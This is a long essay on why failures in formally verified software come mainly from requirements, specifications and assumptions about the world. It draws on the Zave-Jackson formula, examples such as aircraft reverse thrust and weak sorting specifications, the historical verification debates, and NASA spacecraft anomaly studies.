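# Requirements and Specification Errors as the Remaining Source of Failure in Verified Software

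## What a proof about software covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a precise description of how it must behave, called a specification. Another program, the proof checker, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The proof applies to every input the specification covers. Testing, the usual alternative, checks only the inputs that are tried, and a program that handles one input correctly may still mishandle a very similar one. Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) estimates that claiming one failure per thousand inputs, at 99% confidence, takes about 5,000 test cases that reveal no bugs.

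Proofs used to take so much labour that few projects attempted them. Two well-known exceptions are seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. AI is reducing that labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. Success rates were 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

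However easy proofs become, software can meet its specification and still fail the people who depend on it, because the specification required the wrong behavior or relied on a false assumption about the world. A common claim is that the failures remaining after verification come mainly from these errors.

### Requirements live in the world

The vocabulary comes largely from the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. Zave traces it from a joint 1992 paper to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997.

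A requirement is something people need to be true in the world where the software runs. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift, which should come to a floor when somebody presses the button for it. This requirement is about the lift, but the software can only switch a motor on and off and read some sensors, so the specification may describe only those signals. The implementation is the program that has to satisfy the specification.

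A proof that software will stop an elevator level with the floor needs assumptions about the equipment. Jackson supposes that a rising car trips the floor sensor 8.25 inches below floor level and coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor trips will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch low, which is acceptable. If a worn brake lets the car coast 12 inches, the same software still meets its specification but stops the car almost four inches too high.

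Jackson and Zave put the relation in one line:

$$K, S \vdash R$$

Here $K$ stands for the assumptions (Jackson's 1997 paper uses $E$, for environment), $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from $K$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson insists on this reading because if $K \wedge S \Rightarrow R$ just happened to be true of lifts, somebody would have to check it, and it would belong in $K$. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls the line above the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks for much the same argument before anyone calls a system dependable, namely that the required properties follow from the implementation together with assumptions about its environment.

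A program proof establishes something narrower, that the program satisfies $S$. The requirement $R$ appears nowhere in it.

Verification checks that software meets its specification, by testing or by proof. Validation checks that the specification and its assumptions meet the real need. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, also counts the step from domain knowledge $K$ and specification $S$ to requirements $R$ as verification, since a machine could check it if people wrote all three down precisely enough, though he says they seldom do. He limits validation to asking whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world, and he regards the answers as always subjective.

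### Reverse thrust on the runway

Easterbrook gives an example he credits to Michael Jackson. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft slow down after landing but is very dangerous in flight. The control software can't sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so the designers use wheel sensors that pulse as the wheels turn.

- $R$: reverse thrust may be enabled only while the aircraft is moving on the runway; otherwise it must stay disabled.
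- $S$: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel pulses are on.
- $K_1$: the wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- $K_2$: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Together, the last three statements imply $R$. A proof about the control software would establish $S$ for every state the software can reach, but it would not make $K_2$ any more certain. $K_2$ can fail in two ways. If the wheels turn in flight, as in an example from Easterbrook, the software enables reverse thrust in the air. If the wheels slide on a wet runway without turning, the software does not enable reverse thrust when the pilots need it.

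Textbooks illustrate the second case with Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993, killing two people. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers could deploy only once the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Only then did the spoilers and reversers deploy, and the crew could not override the lock-out. Daniel Jackson gives a simplified account, as he warns, in which the aircraft aquaplaned and the software kept reverse thrust off because the wheels weren't turning. According to the report, wheel speed was an alternative trigger for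 the wing spoilers, not for the reversers.

The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that design features had limited the use of the brakes. Warsaw therefore illustrates how a false assumption operates, but it is a poor example of one causing an accident on its own. The logic treated "on the ground" and "both shock absorbers compressed" as equivalent. For nine seconds they weren't, though the systems worked as designed throughout. Daniel Jackson recommends stating critical properties in terms of the world ("on the ground") so that somebody has to defend the equivalence openly.

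Read literally, $R$ forbids reverse thrust in the air but does not require it on the runway, so software that always kept reverse thrust off would satisfy it. Most readers assume the runway requirement without noticing that $R$ omits it.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

The same kind of hole can open in software that controls nothing physical. Sorting a list is, according to *Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on programming by specification, the canonical example for any specification language. A natural first attempt is "the output is in order":

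$$\text{for all positions } i < j \text{ in the output}, \quad out[i] \le out[j]$$

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the condition, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The program is useless, even though the proof that it meets the condition is short and correct.

What the specification lacks is a link between output and input. The right link is that the output must be a permutation of the input: the same items, each appearing the same number of times. Weaker links are tempting, and they fail. For the input [3, 1, 3]:

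| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same set of values | Permutation of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With both conditions in place, only one output is acceptable for each list of numbers, so any program that passes really does sort.

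A sorting specification that requires only sorted output leaves out a condition that is harder to prove: the output must be a permutation of the input. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes student groups who wrote sorting routines and tried to verify them. Apart from the groups whose specifications contradicted themselves, every group could prove that the output was sorted. They had the most trouble proving the permutation condition, so anyone short of time has a reason to prove only that the output is sorted.

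People and AI models both write specifications that a trivial program can satisfy. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of these when they inspected a random sample of their benchmark by hand. Some came from careless AI translation between languages and others from incomplete human originals. In one case, a model satisfied a flawed specification for sorting and removing duplicates by returning the empty list.

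Comparing a new specification with a trusted one can be hard because correct specifications can look quite different. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examines two specifications for sorting a list and removing duplicates. One requires the output to be an ordered permutation of the de-duplicated input, while the other requires it to have no duplicates, be in strictly increasing order, and have the same members as the input. The two are equivalent, but the automated proof search failed to prove it.

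### Weak, over-strong and vacuous

"The output is in order" is a weak specification because it also accepts software that does the wrong thing. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) gives another example of a weak specification, for a routine that checks whether an array is sorted. The original specification required the answer "true" if the array was sorted but did not require "false" otherwise, so a routine that always answers "true" would pass. A second clause required some pair to be out of order if the answer was "false", but this is logically equivalent to the first clause and added nothing. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification.

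An over-strong specification rejects correct software. In an example from *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a specification for a tree-building task required the answer to be a list, so it rejected correct programs that returned a tree object. Mistakes like this tend to be found early, because a correct program fails and someone investigates. A weak specification, which accepts incorrect software, prompts no such investigation. The labels in *CodeSpecBench* are also not always reliable. It marked one specification as weak partly because the specification accepted a valid answer that the benchmark's answer key listed as wrong.

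A vacuous proof succeeds only because its assumptions can never all hold. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a sorting routine that assumes its input has fewer than zero items is provably correct, whatever its code does. Some of the AutoProof students edited advanced annotations without understanding them and accidentally ended up with routines that "vacuously verified". The empty-list program's specification is too weak, but its proof is not vacuous because it holds for ordinary inputs.

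### Five places where an error can survive

Suppose the program satisfies $S$, the assumptions in $K$ are true, $R$ follows from the two, and $R$ is what people need. Then the software does its job. Turn that around, and a failure after a completed proof means that at least one link has broken:

- (a) The requirement is wrong or missing. Nobody wrote down that reverse thrust must be available on the runway.
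- (b) The specification does not capture the requirement. "In order" stands in for "sorted".
- (c) An assumption is false. An aircraft can be on the runway with one shock absorber still extended.
- (d) The faulty part lay outside the proof. In slides on verified systems, Ilya Sergey lists an unverified parser, the component that reads the source text, among the things CompCert's proof took for granted.
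- (e) The proof checker or another tool is wrong. Sergey notes that machine-checked proof still requires trust in the checker.

Verification engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must be correct for a proof to hold but that nobody has proved. It typically includes the hardware, the checker and any unverified code that the proved part relies on. The label "formally verified" does not by itself specify what was verified, against which specifications, or on what trust assumptions. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) describes his practice of telling users all three about his team's work.

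The boundaries between the five categories require some judgement. For example, a bug in an unverified parser makes an assumption of the proof false, so it could go under (c) or (d). It is cleaner to put faulty software under (d) and keep (c) for false beliefs about hardware, users and the physical world.

Whether an error belongs to (b) or (c) can depend on what the designers wrote down. Michael Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. The same error would count as a false assumption if the designers had written down "no current means a shut valve", and as a failure of the specification to capture the requirement if nobody had.

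### Two meanings of "specification error"

Some people use "specification error" only for (b). Others use it for everything from (a) to (c), usually because they don't separate requirements from specifications. Easterbrook points out that many writers treat the requirements as whatever the specification contains, and that a 1998 IEEE standard on requirements doesn't distinguish the two either. According to the abstract of *the engineering roles of requirements and specification*, the practical result is that it becomes unclear what to validate and against what.

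The choice of which categories count as specification errors can reverse a conclusion. In a hypothetical set of ten failures in verified systems, two fall under (b), five under (a) or (c), and three under (d). Specification errors account for 20% of the failures if only (b) counts and 70% if (a) and (c) also count, even if everyone agrees on the category of each failure.

On the wide meaning, part of the clustering claim is also true by logic alone. If a sound proof covers all of the software, (d) and (e) are ruled out, so any remaining failure must fall under (a), (b) or (c). The empirical questions for proved software are therefore how often real proofs fall short of that ideal and how the remaining failures divide among (a), (b) and (c). Testing leaves ordinary coding mistakes behind as well, so it would be a real finding if the failures of well-tested software still came mostly from requirements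 and assumptions.

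## Arguments that proof cannot reach the requirement

People were arguing about the gap between a specification and a real need long before anyone had proved a large program correct. Between 1979 and 1988, three texts argued from principle that program proofs could not deliver what their advocates promised. Several steps in those arguments have turned out to be wrong, but proof still cannot establish that a formal specification captures the informal need behind it.

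### Proofs that nobody reads

A published proof can be wrong for years. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven before Heawood found the flaw. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a theorem earns trust because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own terms, generalize it and use it. They argued that program proofs never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anybody to read, and concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

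That conclusion holds only if proofs need human readers. The computer scientist W. D. Maurer disagreed that they do in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters that the same journal printed that November. Maurer wrote that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, because people trust the compiler. A proof checker can likewise check the individual steps in place of human readers, so people need only read the specification and decide whether to trust the checker.

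De Millo and colleagues were also wrong to predict that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, or about 67 lines of proof per line of code. By 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 per line (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

Their point about requirements has lasted better. A requirement is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Maurer agreed that a proof can't settle whether the specification is right, since "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected verified programs to fail by following instructions too literally, as a union does when it works to rule. One might send out a check for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. He wrote that any bugs left after verification would be specification errors. This is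 an early version of the clustering claim, but he gave no counts to support it.

The informal step is no reason to prefer testing to verification, because a tester also has to decide what the right answer is. De Millo and colleagues said they would not reject verification because of this step, and only wondered how formalists could accommodate it.

They also objected that a proof has value only if people derive the specification and the program independently. In practice, developers revise each in light of the other. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) counters that when the two conflict, a human decides which to change. This is true, but it doesn't make the specification and the program independent. Whether independence matters depends on what the proof is for. If the author copied a property from the code, a proof can still show that the program never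 violates it. But the proof is very poor evidence that anybody wanted the property, because the copy repeats the program's mistakes.

The paper led to less funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2021). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who had also written to the journal, said in a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. He thought it set up a false choice between engineering without any verification and an unrealistic view that only naive proponents held, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

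### Models and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

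Smith argued that designers begin with a model of the world, which must leave out most of the world to be usable. They write both the program and the specification in the model's terms. A proof compares the program with the specification, but it doesn't check the model against the world. Because the machine acts in the world, proof can't rule out failures that come from whatever the model omitted. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". In the terms of Jackson and Zave's formula, his argument concerns both the assumptions $K$ and the requirement $R$.

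One of his examples needs no radar. A program must split a number $C$ into two factors, and the specification is:

$$A \times B = C$$

Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and a proof confirms that this is correct under the one-line specification. Adding that neither factor may be 1 leaves the specification too weak, because the program can still return −1 and −14. Excluding −1 as well fixes the answer for 14 but makes the specification too strong, because no pair of whole numbers satisfies it when $C$ is prime. Smith doesn't mention this problem.

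Smith's refrigerator example shows how much a specification leaves to common sense. A contract might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic meter and a power draw of at most 200 watts. It probably won't forbid the refrigerator from throwing projectiles when someone opens the door. The temperature clause is also too strict, since even a good refrigerator will violate it if a customer unplugs the refrigerator or runs a toaster inside.

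Human operators make the requirement harder to specify. Designers can't specify what operators will do, so they specify the system's behavior relative to the operators' actions. Smith thought this pushed designers towards describing internal signals, such as raising the voltage on a line by three volts, when what matters is that a missile launches only if an attack is real.

Smith is right that a proof about a model is only as good as the model, but people can still learn something about how well the model fits reality. Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof software, compares verification to physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He notes that physicists prove theorems about models and then check the predictions. Newton's laws fail for electrons but are accurate enough to land people on the moon.

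Smith regarded a proof as "at best added insurance" on top of experience with the program in its real setting. Paulson replies that we learn less from experience with software than with most machines, because software is like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

This suggests using measurement to check assumptions about the machinery and proof to check the code. Engineers can measure how far a lift coasts after the motor stops and expect similar lifts to coast about as far. Neither method helps with an assumption nobody has noticed, as happened with the moon at Thule. Smith granted that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model and often exposes mistakes in it, but he saw no reason to think it would have led anyone to consider the moon.

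### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the most sweeping claim in *Program Verification*, that verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable guarantee of program performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but a program running on a machine is a causal, physical system, and only experience can establish how it behaves.

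Fetzer said his target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a University at Buffalo bibliography of the debate, quotes a passage in which Hoare looks forward to mathematical certainty about a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware. Hoare wrote that people could then predict the program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

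Ten verification researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since he cited no published claim that proof gives an absolute guarantee about hardware. They pointed to technical papers that carefully set out the limits of proof, and to existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that absolute verification is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, and that the relative verification that does apply to them is inconclusive. He denied having called verification useless, and said in a later Usenet post that he had consistently accepted it as a branch of applied mathematics.

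By then the two sides disagreed about little except each other's conduct in the debate. Both accepted that a proof about a physical computer depends on assumptions about that computer. *Program and Code* distinguishes the mathematical object from the physical computer by reserving the word "program" for the mathematical object. It adds that even a program in this sense needs an application context to fix its meaning.

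Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, argues in *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list, that a few lines are enough to refute Fetzer. He supposes that the specification is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a physical program against any specification. But Fetzer's claim was about guaranteed performance, and this proof guarantees nothing about performance because the specification requires nothing.

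Paulson more reasonably concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers don't think that, and Paulson reports that they still test the code their proofs assume is correct, the kernel's performance, and whether its interface is what they intended.

### Is a specification just another program?

The regress objection goes back at least to Joshua Turner, another of the 1979 letter writers. A verifier can't use a specification until somebody encodes it for a machine. Turner argued that this encoding is itself a program, about as long as the original and open to the same mistakes. The verifier can show only that two encodings agree. Smith also held that specifications are as prone to bugs as programs.

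Even if Turner is right about length and mistakes, agreement between a program and its specification is still some evidence that the program is right. Suppose that 10% of programs are wrong and that 10% of specifications, written independently, are wrong too. Both are wrong in only 1% of cases. A proof that succeeds at the first attempt rules out a wrong program paired with a right specification, so the chance that the program is wrong falls from 10% to about 1%. But if the same misunderstanding always causes both errors, the chance stays at 10%. De Millo and colleagues' worry about independence is therefore a stronger objection than the regress.

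Turner's assumption about length is also often false. A specification can be short because it leaves out how to get the result. In their response to the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked why anyone would bother to write the program if the specification were less error-prone. Smith's paper contains a good answer, although he used it for another purpose. A specification for delivering milk can require one delivery to each store by the shortest total route, but the program has to work out where to turn. Similarly, $A \times B = C$ does not show how to find the factors of 5,332,114.

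David Crocker (2019), also in a post titled *Fetzer*, gives three reasons to expect fewer errors in a specification than in the program: the specification language is designed with safety in mind, the specification should be much shorter, and people can verify the specification itself. Crocker offers no error counts to support this expectation.

Short specifications are easier for experts to read, but they can still be wrong, as the sorting and factoring examples show. Proving properties of a specification can catch some of these errors before anyone writes the program. For the factoring example, an engineer could ask whether $A \times B = 14$ forces $A$ to lie strictly between 1 and 14. The counterexample $A = 1$ shows that it doesn't, which exposes the flaw. But the engineer had to think of the question, and somebody has to judge whether the property is the right one. Proof therefore doesn't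 remove the need for human judgment, but people may have to judge only a few lines instead of thousands, which is a large practical gain.

The gain shrinks when the requirement is a long list of rules. De Millo and colleagues cited the payroll of the French national railway, which has more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification has to list those rates much as the program does, so Turner is nearly right in this case. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes most systems as very hard to specify formally, though their developers may have plenty of informal specifications, including slide decks, manuals and the behavior of the old system. The regress objection therefore fails as a general argument but is a strong objection for software like payroll.

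### The arithmetic of shares

None of these arguments establishes how often requirements errors cause failures in practice, and percentages can mislead on this question. Suppose investigators trace 100 failures to their causes and attribute 60 to coding errors. The developers then prove the code, which prevents 57 of those 60 failures, and nothing else changes. The share of failures with other causes rises from 40 to 93 percent, although their number is still 40.

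| Cause | Failures before proof | Share before | Failures after proof | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 60 | 60% | 3 | 7% |
| Requirements | 30 | 30% | 30 | 70% |
| Assumptions | 10 | 10% | 10 | 23% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 43 | 100% |

Requirements now account for 70% of failures, up from 30%, although their number hasn't changed. With $r$ requirement failures, $a$ assumption failures, $c$ coding failures before the proof, and a proof that prevents a fraction $e$ of the coding failures, the share is:

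$$\text{requirements share} = \frac{r}{r + a + c(1-e)}$$

The more effective the proof, the larger $e$ is and the higher the share of failures that come from requirements. A high share therefore doesn't show that verification failed or that requirements got worse, and the requirements may even have improved. If writing the specification had exposed enough misunderstandings to halve the requirement failures from 30 to 15, their share would still have risen, to 54%. To keep it at 30%, the developers would have had to cut requirement failures to fewer than six.

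People often quote claims like Nancy Leveson's in support of clustering. The blogger egdaylight quotes Leveson, a software safety researcher who had signed the 1989 letter against Fetzer, as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, requirements deserve a great deal of attention. But her statement only gives a share of accidents, which can't be used to work out how many accidents verification prevented or whether unsafe requirements are becoming more common.

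In the 1979 letters, Richard Hill argued from ten years of experience that specification errors were more serious than coding errors, and cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations. On average, they spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Of those hours, 40% went to enhancements for users and only 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures are weak evidence for his claim because they measure hours of work rather than failures, and a request for a new feature doesn't mean the original specification was wrong.

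To show more, a study would need to count failures by cause before and after verification, using the same rules to assign causes both times. Comparing the results with those from similar unverified software would also help, because requirements can change for reasons unrelated to the proof.

The counts also need a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation, because the same table could describe a falling or a rising rate of requirement failures. If the 100 failures in the example happened over one million hours and the later 43 over two million, the rate fell from 30 to 15 per million hours. If the later period lasted only half a million hours, the rate rose to 60 per million.

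Failures also differ in severity, so preventing 57 that each force a restart may matter less than one remaining failure that destroys a spacecraft. De Millo and colleagues feared that proof would make the remaining failures worse, because designers who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, which they called the "Titanic effect". Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling runtime errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. The example shows that designers left out a safeguard, but not that any failure became more severe as a result. Testing the prediction would require records of the harm done by each failure in systems with and without proofs.

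## Spacecraft anomaly reports

Few organizations publish records of their software problems. For 20 years researchers have relied almost entirely on the bug databases of open-source projects, according to Shape of Code's *Example of an initial analysis of some new NASA data* (2025). NASA is an exception. Its spacecraft teams write up software problems found before launch and in flight, and several research groups have categorized the reports.

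Developers tested this software but did not formally prove it, so the records show errors that remained after testing rather than after a proof. The records are still relevant to the clustering claim because coding errors also remain after testing.

### Voyager and Galileo in testing

Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), analyzed 387 software errors from two planetary spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, that engineers had found late, during integration and system testing. In a 1993 paper, Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors (together 54% of the 387) as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The two safety-related counts and the findings below come from a 2017 blog summary with the same title as the paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*.

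Lutz traced each error back from the program fault to the human error behind it, then to the flaw in the development process that made the human error likely. Suppose a program acts on a sensor reading that can't be right. The program fault is a missing check on the reading. The human error might be that the programmer didn't know the sensor could produce such values, and the process flaw might be that nobody had documented how the sensor behaves.

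The program faults fell into four types:

- **Behavioral faults:** the software has the required function but performs it incorrectly. They made up 52% of Voyager's safety-related errors and 47% of Galileo's.
- **Operating faults:** the software omits a required operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- **Conditional faults:** a condition or limit has the wrong value. Of these, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all errors.
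- **Interface faults:** the software interacts incorrectly with other parts of the system.

About half of the safety-related errors were therefore departures from the functional requirements, which verification is supposed to catch. Problems with requirements appear only among the underlying causes of the errors. Behavioral, operating and conditional faults came mainly from people failing to recognize or understand a requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams, often the systems engineers.

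Missing requirements were a factor in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognizing requirements. Those errors are a subset of the 209 safety-related errors, out of 387 errors in total. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often originate in design.

These totals do not distinguish missing requirements from misunderstood ones, but the two affect a proof differently. If a programmer misreads a correct specification, the proof fails and reveals the mistake, whereas a requirement nobody thought of is also missing from the specification, so the proof succeeds without it. Lutz recommended formal specifications alongside the natural-language ones, and explicit requirements for "defensive design", such as checking inputs and protecting against overflow. A proof can cover those requirements once they are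 written down.

In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) recall that most of the critical anomalies in testing "involved requirements or interfaces". A summary that omits "or interfaces" makes a stronger claim than they do. Prokop, in a NASA paper on incorrect behavior in aerospace software, cites Lutz on where safety-related errors most commonly arise.

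### Surprises in flight

*Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) compares 326 anomaly reports from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers with 189 from seven spacecraft after launch. The study included every available rover report, but only the flight reports that the projects had ranked as most critical. The seven spacecraft were Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini, Deep Space 1, Stardust, Mars Climate Orbiter, and Mars Polar Lander. NASA lost the last two at Mars.

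Unlike a bug report, an anomaly report doesn't imply that the software is wrong. A tester or operator files one whenever the system does something unexpected, even if the software turns out to be correct. Each report includes a description of the event, a later analysis, and the action the project took to close the matter.

Lutz and Mikulski adapted an IBM scheme called Orthogonal Defect Classification, which gives each report four labels. "Activity" is what was going on when the anomaly occurred, and "trigger" is the condition that exposed it. "Target" is what engineers fixed, and "type" is the kind of fix. For example, one rover tester wrongly assumed that some heaters would stay off when the software changed modes. Engineers corrected the design document, so the target was information, not software, and the type was documentation. Both researchers classified every report separately, then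 settled their disagreements by discussion.

They were looking for "requirements discovery", their term for learning about a new requirement or learning something new about an existing one. They found it happening in four ways:

| What people discovered | What they changed | Rover testing (326 reports) | Critical, in flight (189 reports) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | Flight software | 35 | 11 |
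| An unexpected interaction between requirements | Operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| Their own misunderstanding of a requirement | Documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Their own misunderstanding of a requirement | Nothing | 22 | 4 |
| Total | | 65 (20%) | 25 (13%) |

An outflow of debris temporarily blinded one spacecraft, making its position hard to determine, and engineers added requirements so that the software could handle similar events. Another spacecraft performed an aerobraking maneuver twice because new software was loaded into memory that was still in use, and the team added a procedure to prevent a repeat. Some misunderstandings were reasonable, as on one spacecraft where "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it.

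The software met its requirements in the 34 reports of misunderstanding. Excluding those reports, 38 of the test reports (12%) and 18 of the flight reports (10%) involve a missing requirement or an unexpected interaction.

These shares are hard to reconcile with the usual summary of the 1993 study, but much of the gap may come from differences in method. In 1993 Lutz asked why people had made each mistake, whereas the later study's labels record what people changed in response. If a programmer misread a requirement and wrote the wrong code, the error would count as a requirements problem under the 1993 method but as an ordinary software fix under the later one. Anomaly reports also include many events that involved no software error, which enlarges the denominator, and the later study didn't count interface faults separately.

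Some of the difference may be real, however. Lutz and Mikulski (2003), in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, took the small number of critical requirements problems after launch as a sign that testing removes such problems well. If they are right, requirements problems make up a smaller share of the failures left after testing than of the errors that testing finds, the opposite of what the clustering claim predicts. But the inference relies on comparing different spacecraft, which Lutz and Mikulski call only "roughly comparable", and different ways of assigning causes.

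### What the engineers changed

The same paper breaks down the 189 flight reports by outcome. In 145 cases the project changed something other than the flight software, such as a procedure, a document or software on the ground. The other 44 reports called for flight software fixes. Fifteen led to changes in the code alone, 11 to new requirements and nine to changes in design logic. Two led to repairs of faulty patches, one was handled with an existing emergency command, one called for a fix that never went ahead, and five lacked the information needed to classify them.

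None of the 11 new requirements corrected an old one that had been wrong. Four of them compensated for hardware that had failed or behaved unexpectedly. When a damaged solar panel couldn't deploy as planned, for instance, engineers gave the flight software a new capability. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement $R$ hadn't changed, because people still needed the same things from the spacecraft. But an assumption in $K$ had become false, so the engineers had to write a new specification $S$ that would still satisfy $R$. Calling this a requirements error is a stretch, although better contingency planning might have prepared for it.

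The other seven new requirements dealt with rare events, three of which were overflows. In one, both units in a redundant pair failed, a message queue overflowed, and the computer restarted. Formal verification is well suited to showing that a queue can't overflow. Engineers attempting a proof would probably have found the problem or written down an assumption that ruled it out, such as that both units never fail together. So a proof could have caught even some of the faults classified as missing requirements.

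A fix made in code doesn't show that the error began there. One fix corrected software that reinitialized something to "on" instead of "off", which looks like an ordinary coding mistake. Others adjusted a timeout or updated a bias or filter. In those cases, the old code may have matched its specification exactly, using a number that turned out to be wrong for the real spacecraft. If so, verification would not have caught the error.

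Lutz and Mikulski also checked whether projects had worked around flight software problems by changing something easier, since a new procedure is cheaper and less risky than new software on a distant spacecraft. They found six such cases among the 145 and judged that none involved a missing flight software requirement. In their other 2003 paper, they count seven procedural fixes as responses to new requirements, but the two results are compatible because a rule such as "send only one stream of data at a time" can be a requirement on the operators instead of the software. The 189 reports therefore contain 11 new requirements on flight software, or 18 new requirements including those on operators.

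Careful classifiers can arrive at different totals. The 2004 paper covers a slightly larger set of 199 critical flight reports, again with 44 fixes to flight software. It attributes roughly a third of those fixes to new requirements and divides the rest evenly between design and code. The earlier table has 11 new requirements, nine design fixes and 15 code fixes. The five reports left unclassified in 2003 may account for part of the difference.

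### Different denominators

The choice of which reports to count matters more than these small disagreements. The table below uses only missing requirements that led to flight software changes, as Lutz and Mikulski counted them in 2003:

| Reports counted | Reports | Missing requirements | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rover testing, all | 326 | 35 | 11% |
| Rover testing, flight software fixes | 160 | 35 | 22% |
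| Critical in flight, all | 189 | 11 | 6% |
| Critical in flight, flight software fixes | 44 | 11 | 25% |
| Critical in flight, requirement, design or code changes | 35 | 11 | 31% |

The 11 events are 6% of 189 or 31% of 35. The right denominator is 189 for estimating how often a critical anomaly in flight exposes a gap in the software's requirements. A count of 35 is closer to the right denominator for studying what kinds of flight software faults remain after testing, but it leaves out the unclassified reports and the ground software.

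The rover percentages hardly changed as more data came in. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) added 137 reports to the test set, for a total of 463, and found 46 missing requirements among 218 flight software fixes, or 21%. The number of test reports that led to no fix fell from 67 to 64 even though the set had grown, so some reports had apparently changed category.

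Among the 199 critical flight reports, the most common remedy was to change a procedure or a document (31%), ahead of ground software (23%) and flight software (22%). In 41 cases the team wrote a new procedure or updated an old one. In another 17, a suitable procedure already existed and nobody had used it. A proof about the flight software would have prevented none of these 58 anomalies unless it also covered what the operators do. This data supports the clustering claim much more strongly if missing procedures count as missing requirements than if only requirements on software count.

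These reports can't provide failure rates, because the studies don't relate them to time in operation. By the cut-off in August 2001, Galileo had been in flight for nearly 12 years and Stardust for two and a half. The number of critical reports per spacecraft ranged from eight to 61, and three of the seven spacecraft accounted for 149 of the 199. Spacecraft with more reports may have had worse software, longer missions or more diligent staff.

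### A mission where coding faults led

*Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from a different NASA project, a large safety-critical mission with 21 software components and millions of lines of code. The data came from about 2,500 change requests filed over ten years because software did not conform to a requirement.

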